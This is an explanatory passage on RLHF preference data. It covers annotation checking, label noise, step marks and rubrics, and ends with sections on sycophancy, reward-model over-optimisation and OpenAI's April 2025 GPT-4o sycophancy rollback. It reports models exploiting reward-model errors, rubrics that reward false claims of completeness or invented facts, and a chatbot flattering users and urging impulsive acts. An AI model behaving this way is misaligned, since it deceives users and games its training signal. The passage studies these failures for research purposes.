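An AI model drafted the guidance for each pair. The guidance covered the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, the qualities a user would want, and how to judge this particular case. Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

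The three sets contained different comparisons of similar kinds. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each set and found that the results differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain checking is smaller than that, so it may only reflect differences between the sets. The 3.2-point gain from checking with tools is far larger. It makes sense that tools would help, because an annotator who cannot tell whether a deadline is right gains little from reading the answer more carefully.

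A separate experiment compared ways of filtering a random sample of unchecked pairs. Filtering by a group of AI models alone raised the score by 0.1 points over the starting model, which could easily be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI models similar pairs that people had already labelled improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

The full project used this last method on a large scale. Over eight rounds, people labelled some pairs, AI models labelled others using the human-labelled pairs as examples, and the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong. The score rose to 79.0 when they trained only on pairs that passed the checks, and to 83.0 when they also swapped the winner and loser in pairs that had failed. The score stayed between 74 and 75 when they used the same procedure without human examples.

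More data did not make up for a lack of checking. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not beat the starting model, but about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. When people later reviewed a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the final filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

### What reward-model benchmarks measure

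In a typical reward-model benchmark, each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and the score is how often the reward model ranks the better one higher. This is a reasonable check for gross mistakes, but it does not show how well the reward model will judge the answers a language model learns to write during training.

Some scores also hide large weaknesses. One earlier reward model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly in 92% of cases where style favoured the better answer, but in only 54% where style favoured the worse one. The main Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97% and 87%.

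RewardBench, long the standard benchmark for reward models, has become a poor guide to their quality. The Skywork researchers found that as scores on it rose from about 80 to over 90, results on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. So they also used four reward models, two old and two new, to train two language models by reinforcement learning. The last two columns of the table show the language models' average scores on four tests of their answers.

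| Reward model used for training | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older Skywork, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older Skywork, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Ranking the reward models by their average score on seven benchmarks gives the same order as ranking them by the results of the language models trained with them. On RewardBench alone, the older 27B model would rank above the new 4B one, even though training with the 4B model produced better language models. Llama trained with the older 8B model did worse than Llama with fine-tuning alone, even though that reward model scored 93.1 on RewardBench.

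This is only modest evidence that a broad average predicts later performance, because it comes from four reward models. AI judges also grade these language-model tests, so the results may partly reflect their preferences. But in a separate check against human judgements, the new 8B reward model agreed with people 81% of the time, versus 74% for GPT-4o. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning with each way of checking comparisons, so nobody knows how much of the 3.2-point gain would carry over to a chatbot's answers.

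### Deliberately flipped comparisons

Other researchers have swapped the winner and loser in a known share of comparisons and measured the effect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets and concluded that these flips did no harm until they reached 30 to 40% of comparisons. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, trained a model with DPO on one of the same datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell steadily, from 63.6% with no added flips to 61.3% with 20%, 58.5% with 30% and 55.2% with 40%.

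The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest. With 30% of labels flipped, Shen and colleagues' reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, and the DPO model kept 92%. These percentages make the harm look small because guessing is right half the time, which is already 79% of the DPO model's best accuracy of 63.6%. The DPO model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

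Random labelling errors can do a second kind of damage that accuracy doesn't measure, by shrinking the gap between scores. Suppose 82% of annotators prefer B, and 30% of labels are flipped at random. The share of labels favouring B falls to 0.82 × 0.7 + 0.18 × 0.3, or about 63%. A reward model with enough data still ranks B first, so its accuracy does not change, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 1.5 to about 0.5. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, the trained chatbot would write B only 74% of the time instead of 95%. A smaller β could offset this for one pair but not for all pairs, because flips shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones.

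Experiments show the same pattern. Shen and colleagues found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but the ranking of the answers mostly stayed the same. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), flipping 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers halved with 16% of labels flipped for one model and 33% for another. The scores also became more closely tied to the answers' length as the labels became less informative.

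Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how errors in preference data affect a model's answers. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, so their data started with no errors. They then added errors, trained a smaller model with DPO, and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those it gave before training. Below an error rate of 30%, each 10-point increase in errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at an error rate of 45%, but it did harm at 50%.

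This curve helps explain why other studies find a steady loss. Their "0% flipped" data already contains errors, so they start further along the curve. If 20% of labels are already wrong, flipping 30% at random brings the total to 38%, close to the steep part. Gao and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 19 to 37% for crowd workers on one dataset. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, though such estimates may include honest disagreement. Errors in the test labels also make the measured change smaller, as in the studies of label cleaning.

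Studies also differ in what they mean by corruption. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced ratings with random ones instead of reversing them. The average RewardBench score fell from 0.84 to 0.80 when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 0.76 when half were. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so making half the labels random does about as much damage as flipping a quarter of them.

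Most of these experiments spread errors at random, whereas real mistakes cluster on ambiguous prompts or follow features such as length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flipped label depend on the example, and found that ordinary DPO's performance dropped quickly as flips increased. Good results with random flips are therefore a poor reason to check labels less carefully.

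### Training methods that tolerate flips

The noise-tolerant method for picture D also works for comparisons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that each label has some chance η of being reversed, and build this into the loss. If d is the gap between the scores of the labelled winner and loser, the corrected loss is

−ln[(e^d + a)/(e^d + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η).

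The correction matters most for labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. Suppose the model scores the labelled winner 3 points below the loser. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the score gap then has a magnitude of 0.95, close to its maximum of 1. With η at 20%, the corrected loss reduces this to 0.12, because the label is probably wrong. However, the model may also learn little from a correct label that contradicts its scores.

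Wang and colleagues tested the correction on HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the resulting answers over those of the starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. For reward models, the answer tested was the highest-scoring of 20.

| Method | Dialogue: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary loss | 80.0, 78.3, 69.7 | 79.4, 76.4, 69.1 |
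| Reward model, corrected loss | 81.4, 78.9, 72.6 | 82.8, 83.2, 77.5 |
| DPO, ordinary loss | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| DPO, corrected loss | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

Ordinary DPO lost more than the ordinary reward model here, perhaps because choosing among 20 answers depends only on their ranking. But with a smaller model, Qwen-3-1.7B, both lost between 17 and 20 points when 40% of the comparisons were flipped, so DPO does not always lose more.

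The corrected loss helped even when the researchers flipped no labels, which they attribute to errors already in the data. Ordinary DPO may also have been a weak method for that task, because IPO, an older alternative that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, scored 86.5 on the unflipped summaries, about the same as corrected DPO. Wu and colleagues' noise-tolerant version of DPO had a higher win rate with 40% of labels flipped (61.7%) than with none (56.7%), so small differences in such tests are weak evidence.

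Simpler defences had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a larger β did not reduce the harm from wrong labels and sometimes made it worse. Removing pairs the model was unsure about helped with some kinds of error.

Wang and colleagues' correction does not require an exact error rate, because in theory overestimating it still leads to the right preferences. But the true rate must be below 50% for every kind of comparison. If most annotators prefer the long answer with the wrong deadline, a model trained with the corrected loss will learn to prefer it too.

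## Asking experts for step-by-step marks and written criteria

Marking a long answer wrong does not show where the error is. Suppose a model is asked for a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. It calls the numerator x and writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes that x = 7. The third equation should be 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. If an annotator only marks the whole solution wrong, training discourages the two correct equations as well as the faulty one.

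The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If nine in ten solutions fail, learning that one more has failed provides only 0.15 bits of information. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning which of 20 equally likely steps contains the first mistake adds another 4.3 bits. Marking an answer "right" can also mislead, because a model sometimes reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

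Experts can give more precise feedback by marking each step, or by writing down what a good answer must contain.

### Marking each step of a solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of step marking, though it is now mostly of historical interest. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a difficult mathematics dataset. In most of the project, they stopped at the first mistake. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because that might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test solutions. The final training set had about 800,000 step marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

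The team mostly asked people to mark solutions that its current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so the human marks were likely to improve it. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. If it gives the three equations above probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, the solution scores 0.095. A solution with three steps at 0.97 each scores 0.91.

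To test the reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of many solutions to each of 500 unseen MATH problems, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the model trained on step-by-step marks picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

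The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of step marks. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, which their large reward model marked in place of human annotators. The models trained on step marks did better at every dataset size. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found similar final accuracy with both kinds of feedback, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of step marks. They did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much step marks would improve it.

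Researchers have since largely replaced human step marks with automatic estimates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model finishes a solution many times from each step, and the step is marked by how often those attempts reach the correct answer. Suppose seven of eight attempts from 5x = 2(3x − 7) reach the correct answer, 14, but only one of eight does from the next step, 5x = 6x − 7. The drop from 88% to 13% locates the mistake without a human annotator. But the method needs a lot of computing, and a wrong step can get a good mark if the model often recovers from it.

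Other projects use judge models, which according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) produce better step marks than repeated continuations. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step marks. It rewards a model for correctly predicting whether a solution's final answer is right, and the model learns to check the steps because that helps it predict. *GRAIL* (2026) notes that automatic step marks often give worse results, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model in training can exploit the errors of a learned step marker. Reliable checks of the final answer, which are common in mathematics and coding, are harder to exploit.

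### Writing a rubric

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no final answer that a program can check. Experts can write a rubric for these questions instead. HealthBench, a 2025 test from OpenAI, pairs 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 criteria written by physicians, about ten per conversation. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and some criteria count for more than others.

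In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe how experts write rubrics for Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data. The expert begins by reading several models' answers and restating what the user wants and why. For example, one user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. An expert who takes the request at face value might reward lists of beginner vocabulary, which would be useless to this user.

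The writer then turns the restated aim into criteria that a judge model can answer with yes or no. Each criterion should test the smallest meaningful unit. Factual criteria should include the right answer, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. Some requirements are unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks even if the user never mentions them.

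Next, the person who wrote the criteria marks a reference answer by hand and checks whether the judge model gives the same marks. At Surge, one criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the judge model flagged the words "his heart". The writer changed the criterion to specify repeated initial consonants in stressed syllables, and the model then judged the poem correctly.

Even a judge that passes every answer will agree with the writer about a good one, so the writer also tests the judge on an edited version that should fail. For a criterion that requires a 60-day deadline, the writer could change "60 days" to "90 days". If the judge still passes the answer, the criterion needs rewriting.

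Experts differ on whether rubric writers should see models' answers first. Surge's writers see them, which helps them cover mistakes that models really make. Zhang and colleagues showed their writers only the request, so that the writers wouldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already preferred.

### From marks to a reward

Mehta and colleagues sort criteria into required, bonus and penalty items and combine them as

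reward = R + αB − βP,

where R is the share of required criteria that the answer meets, B is the share of bonus criteria it meets, and P is the share of penalty criteria it violates. The numbers α and β set how much bonuses and penalties count.

Take the tenant who wants a deposit back, and suppose the law allows 60 days for a claim. A short rubric might look like this:

| Type | Criterion | Answer A (long) | Answer B (short) |
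|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Says that the tenant has 60 days to make a claim | No | Yes |
| Required | Tells the tenant to ask for the deposit in writing | Yes | Yes |
| Required | Names evidence to keep, such as photographs | Yes | No |
| Required | Says where to complain if the landlord refuses | Yes | Yes |
| Bonus | Offers to draft the letter | No | Yes |
| Penalty | Gives no deadline other than 60 days | No | Yes |

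Each answer meets three of the four required criteria, so each would score 0.75 on those alone. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, A scores 0.75 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.25 and B scores 0.75 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.95. An answer that gives the wrong deadline and one that leaves it out both fail the first criterion, but the penalty lowers only the first one's score.

Most of the training experiments with rubrics described here use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose two more answers score 0.75 and 0.65. The four scores then average 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Training makes B more likely because it is 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and A less likely because it is 1.6 below.

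If all of a model's answers to a prompt score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens when a very hard or very easy task is marked only pass or fail. With a rubric, an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria can still score higher than one that meets 15.

### Criteria that reward bad answers

A model can learn the wrong behaviour from a rubric whose criteria are too vague, too literal or too finely divided. In the deposit example, "Is the answer thorough?" would reward the long answer with the wrong deadline. If the deadline criterion were split into "mentions a deadline", "gives it in days" and "says 60 days", an answer with a deadline of 90 days would get two marks out of three.

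Zhang and colleagues give an example of an AI-written rubric that took a user's request too literally. The user asked for code to convert SQL database queries into the format of another database, MongoDB, "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, and the human-written rubric required the answer to say so and define a subset that the code would support. The model-written rubric required the code to handle every case and to use particular programming tools that the user hadn't asked for. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to be complete over an honest one with working code for a subset.

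Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it accepted an answer that assumed 3% and rejected one that asked for the rate. A chatbot trained on many such criteria would learn to make up missing facts.

Even a good rubric can fail if the judge model applies it badly. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge marked one answer as lacking it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. If a program combines separate yes-or-no marks, as in the formula above, the judge can't make this trade-off.

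### Surge AI's test of expert rubrics

Mehta and colleagues tested their approach on 1,000 tasks, mostly professional writing and planning. Experts wrote the tasks and 10 to 40 criteria for each, and a second expert reviewed them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the tasks and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini graded the responses during training. All criteria were required, so the reward was the share of criteria met, and this experiment didn't test bonuses or penalties.

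| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF, share of tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
| MultiChallenge, share of tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

After training, the small model did about as well on the held-out tasks as an untrained model roughly 60 times its size, which met 73.9% of the criteria. The results on the two outside benchmarks are more convincing, because other people wrote those tests. The held-out tasks came from the same process as the training tasks, so a model could improve on them partly by learning patterns specific to that process. The largest gain, 22.1 points, was on remembering instructions through a long conversation, although every training task had only one user message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements is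 the same skill whether they arrive together or one at a time.

These results come from a single training run, so another run might give somewhat different gains. More seriously, the study compares the trained model with the same model before training, not with a model trained the same way using cheaper rubrics. The gains could therefore come from the expert-written tasks, or from reinforcement learning with any reasonable criteria, rather than from the expert rubrics.

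The researchers point out that their gain on AdvancedIF is larger than the 6.7 points another project achieved with model-written rubrics, but they acknowledge that the other project used a different starting model and training procedure. This study can't establish that expert rubrics are worth buying, a conclusion in which Surge AI has a commercial interest.

### Expert rubrics against model-written ones

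RubricBench measures how well rubrics help a judge model choose between two answers. It has 1,147 pairs, chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. The table shows how often several judge models chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge model | No rubric | Rubric written by the judge model | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
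| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The seven judge models in the study were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four of its own rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced didn't match any human one.

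The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, since the researchers picked pairs that mislead judges. These models also date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may write better criteria. Above all, RubricBench measures choices between finished answers, so it doesn't show how much a chatbot would gain from training on human rubrics.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards* by training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different kinds of feedback on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. They then tested it on 1,000 others using the physicians' rubrics. When the feedback used a rubric, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10.

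| Training feedback | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating with a model-written rubric | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating with a physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge's rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training on physicians' rubrics worked no better than training on model-written rubrics based on reference answers. The 1.1-point difference could easily be chance, but the test should, if anything, have favoured the physicians' rubrics, because physicians also wrote the test's criteria. The result also runs against the interest of the researchers' employer, Scale AI, which sells human labels.

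Experts still matter, because the model-written rubrics scored 3.9 points lower without reference answers, which stand in for expert guidance here. The lack of reference answers may also explain part of the difference from RubricBench, where the models had only the request to work from. In medicine at least, one good answer may give a model enough expert knowledge to write the rubric. This is worth testing before paying experts to write every criterion.

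Gunjal and colleagues also varied the rubrics. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, worked worse than criteria written for each question. Removing the penalty items left the score at 37.2%, perhaps because models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

### Refining rubrics automatically

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) try to improve model-written rubrics by testing them on real answers. Their program collects answers to each task from a strong model and a weak one. Each criterion's edge is the share of the strong model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weak model's answers that do. If all five strong answers meet a criterion but only one of three weak answers does, its edge is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. A criterion that every answer meets has an edge of 0, and a negative edge suggests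 that the criterion rewards the wrong thing.

The program drafts five rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any missing requirements from the request. It then has one model write a deliberately bad answer and another find its faults, and adds criteria for any faults the rubric doesn't cover. It does the same with an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric, this time looking for omissions. Finally, it deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive answer could meet. The cycle can then run again.

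The researchers ranked eight models' answers using Rubricon's rubrics and using expert rubrics. Over four benchmarks, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The best rival method reached 0.39. On RubricBench, when Rubricon's rubrics gave two answers clearly different scores, they favoured the one people preferred in 59.8% of pairs, so even after refinement the rubrics often disagreed with people.

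On HealthBench, a model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 3.2 points higher (95% interval 2.1 to 4.3) than the same model trained with the rival's rubrics. The test did not include a model trained with the physicians' rubrics, so it shows only that Rubricon beats another automatic method. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, and expect this to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

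Model-written rubrics are also available in much larger numbers. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used web documents to generate 101,847 questions with about 11 criteria each. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a small model trained with these rubrics scored 52.7, compared with 49.7 after fine-tuning on the reference answers to the same questions and 48.3 after reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. On HealthBench, the model scored 41.5 with rubric training and at most 36.1 with either alternative.

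The risks grow when a model repeatedly trains on rubrics it has written itself. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that two or three rounds worked well for a model with 8 billion parameters. When they deliberately kept training a 30-billion-parameter model this way, its score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round. One round earlier, the share of answers that scored either 0 or almost full marks had risen from 5% to 20%. The researchers suggest stopping when this share jumps.

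## When human raters are wrong in the same direction

When raters share a mistake, a majority vote doesn't correct it and agreement statistics don't reveal it. One such mistake is preferring answers that agree with the user. Careful raters and experts writing rubrics can both make it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that shared working conditions may also bias many raters in the same way.

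### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a tenant tells a chatbot that the deadline for claiming a deposit back is 90 days, when it is 60. Raters score each answer by its quality plus a bonus of 0.3 if it agrees with the user. An answer that corrects the tenant has a quality of 1.0 and gets no bonus. An answer that accepts the 90 days has a quality of 0.8, so it scores 1.1 with the bonus. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap of 0.1 means 52.5% of raters choose the second answer.

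The majority would choose the agreeing answer about 69% of the time with 100 raters, and practically every time with 10,000. Hiring more people therefore makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong preference.

Now suppose the chatbot is equally likely to write either answer, and the developers have it write several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. The correcting answer is kept only if every attempt produces it, so the agreeing answer is kept 75% of the time with two attempts, 94% with four and 99.6% with eight.

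Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The formula behind DPO gives odds of e^(0.1/β) to 1 that the trained model agrees, where β again sets the strength of the drift penalty. The model agrees 55% of the time when β is 0.5, 73% when it is 0.1 and 88% when it is 0.05. The same training also makes clear, well-organised answers more common, so the model can improve on average while accepting more false claims.

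This fault is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they should hear something else. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that training increases it when, roughly, agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers that the starting model writes. The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it accepts the false deadline 1% of the time, training with β at 0.05 raises this to only 7%, so a model that reliably gets the facts right is harder to make sycophantic.

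The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n chose more sycophantic answers on those questions and less sycophantic ones on the rest. RLHF can thus reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores corrections higher, as it did on most of these questions.

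### When a higher score means a worse answer

The bonus in the deposit example comes from the raters. A reward model also makes its own mistakes because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, and training exploits those mistakes too. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised a language model against them. As optimisation continued, the large model's score, which they treated as the truth, first rose and then fell.

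For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

R = d(a − bd), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the program picks the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, the largest number in the experiments.

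Random errors in the scores cannot explain such a fall. If quality and the errors both follow a bell curve, and the errors have a quarter of the variance, quality rises by 0.8 points on average for each extra point of score, so it rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the fall to answers that are unlike those in the comparisons. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

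More comparisons reduced over-optimisation, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The drift penalty only had an effect like that of stopping training earlier, though this result may depend on the settings. Methods like DPO also over-optimise, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in those methods and may have made it worse.

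The benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the attainable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable improvement by only about 41%. To get the full improvement, the model also has to be allowed to drift further as the data grows, but drifting too far risks over-optimisation.

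In both studies, a model supplied the labels, and its judgement was correct by definition. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that their experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Better data can bring a reward model closer to its raters, but if they all give answers extra credit for agreement, the reward model will still learn to do the same. The raters' measured approval would also keep rising, because they like the extra agreement.

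### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

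OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that the company trains model updates with several reward signals at once. The update it discusses added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its account includes no experiment that separates these causes.

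A made-up example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the correction scores higher overall by 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the agreeing answer scores higher by 0.02. Only the weights have changed, and a further small shift would make little difference to most other answers.

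The update then did well in most of its tests, including OpenAI's standard evaluations and a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. If users reward agreement, these measures have the same bias as the new training signal, so the favourable trial result was not independent evidence that the model was better.

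Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks didn't test for it. OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

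OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to offer volunteers an early trial and to announce even small updates. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would put heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

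### How much raters favour agreement

People seem to like sycophantic answers about their own lives. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a personal conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

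The sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right (by about 25% in the live chats) and less willing to repair the relationship (by about 10%). Participants nevertheless trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies higher, by 9% in both of the experiments covered in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. They were also more inclined to use the model again, which is a problem for OpenAI's plan if it measures long-term satisfaction by whether users return.

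The comparisons developers use for training show a weaker preference for answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

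*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated warranted agreement from sycophancy by having an AI model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

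| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement concerns valid claims, which a chatbot should agree with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data does not support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They add that a model could still overgeneralize from warranted agreement and learn that agreeing with users is always good.

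The small averages are only partly reassuring. In the deposit example, the same measure would be 5 points (52.5% minus 47.5%), yet the trained model could accept the false deadline 88% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so their study can't show how far the preference would grow.

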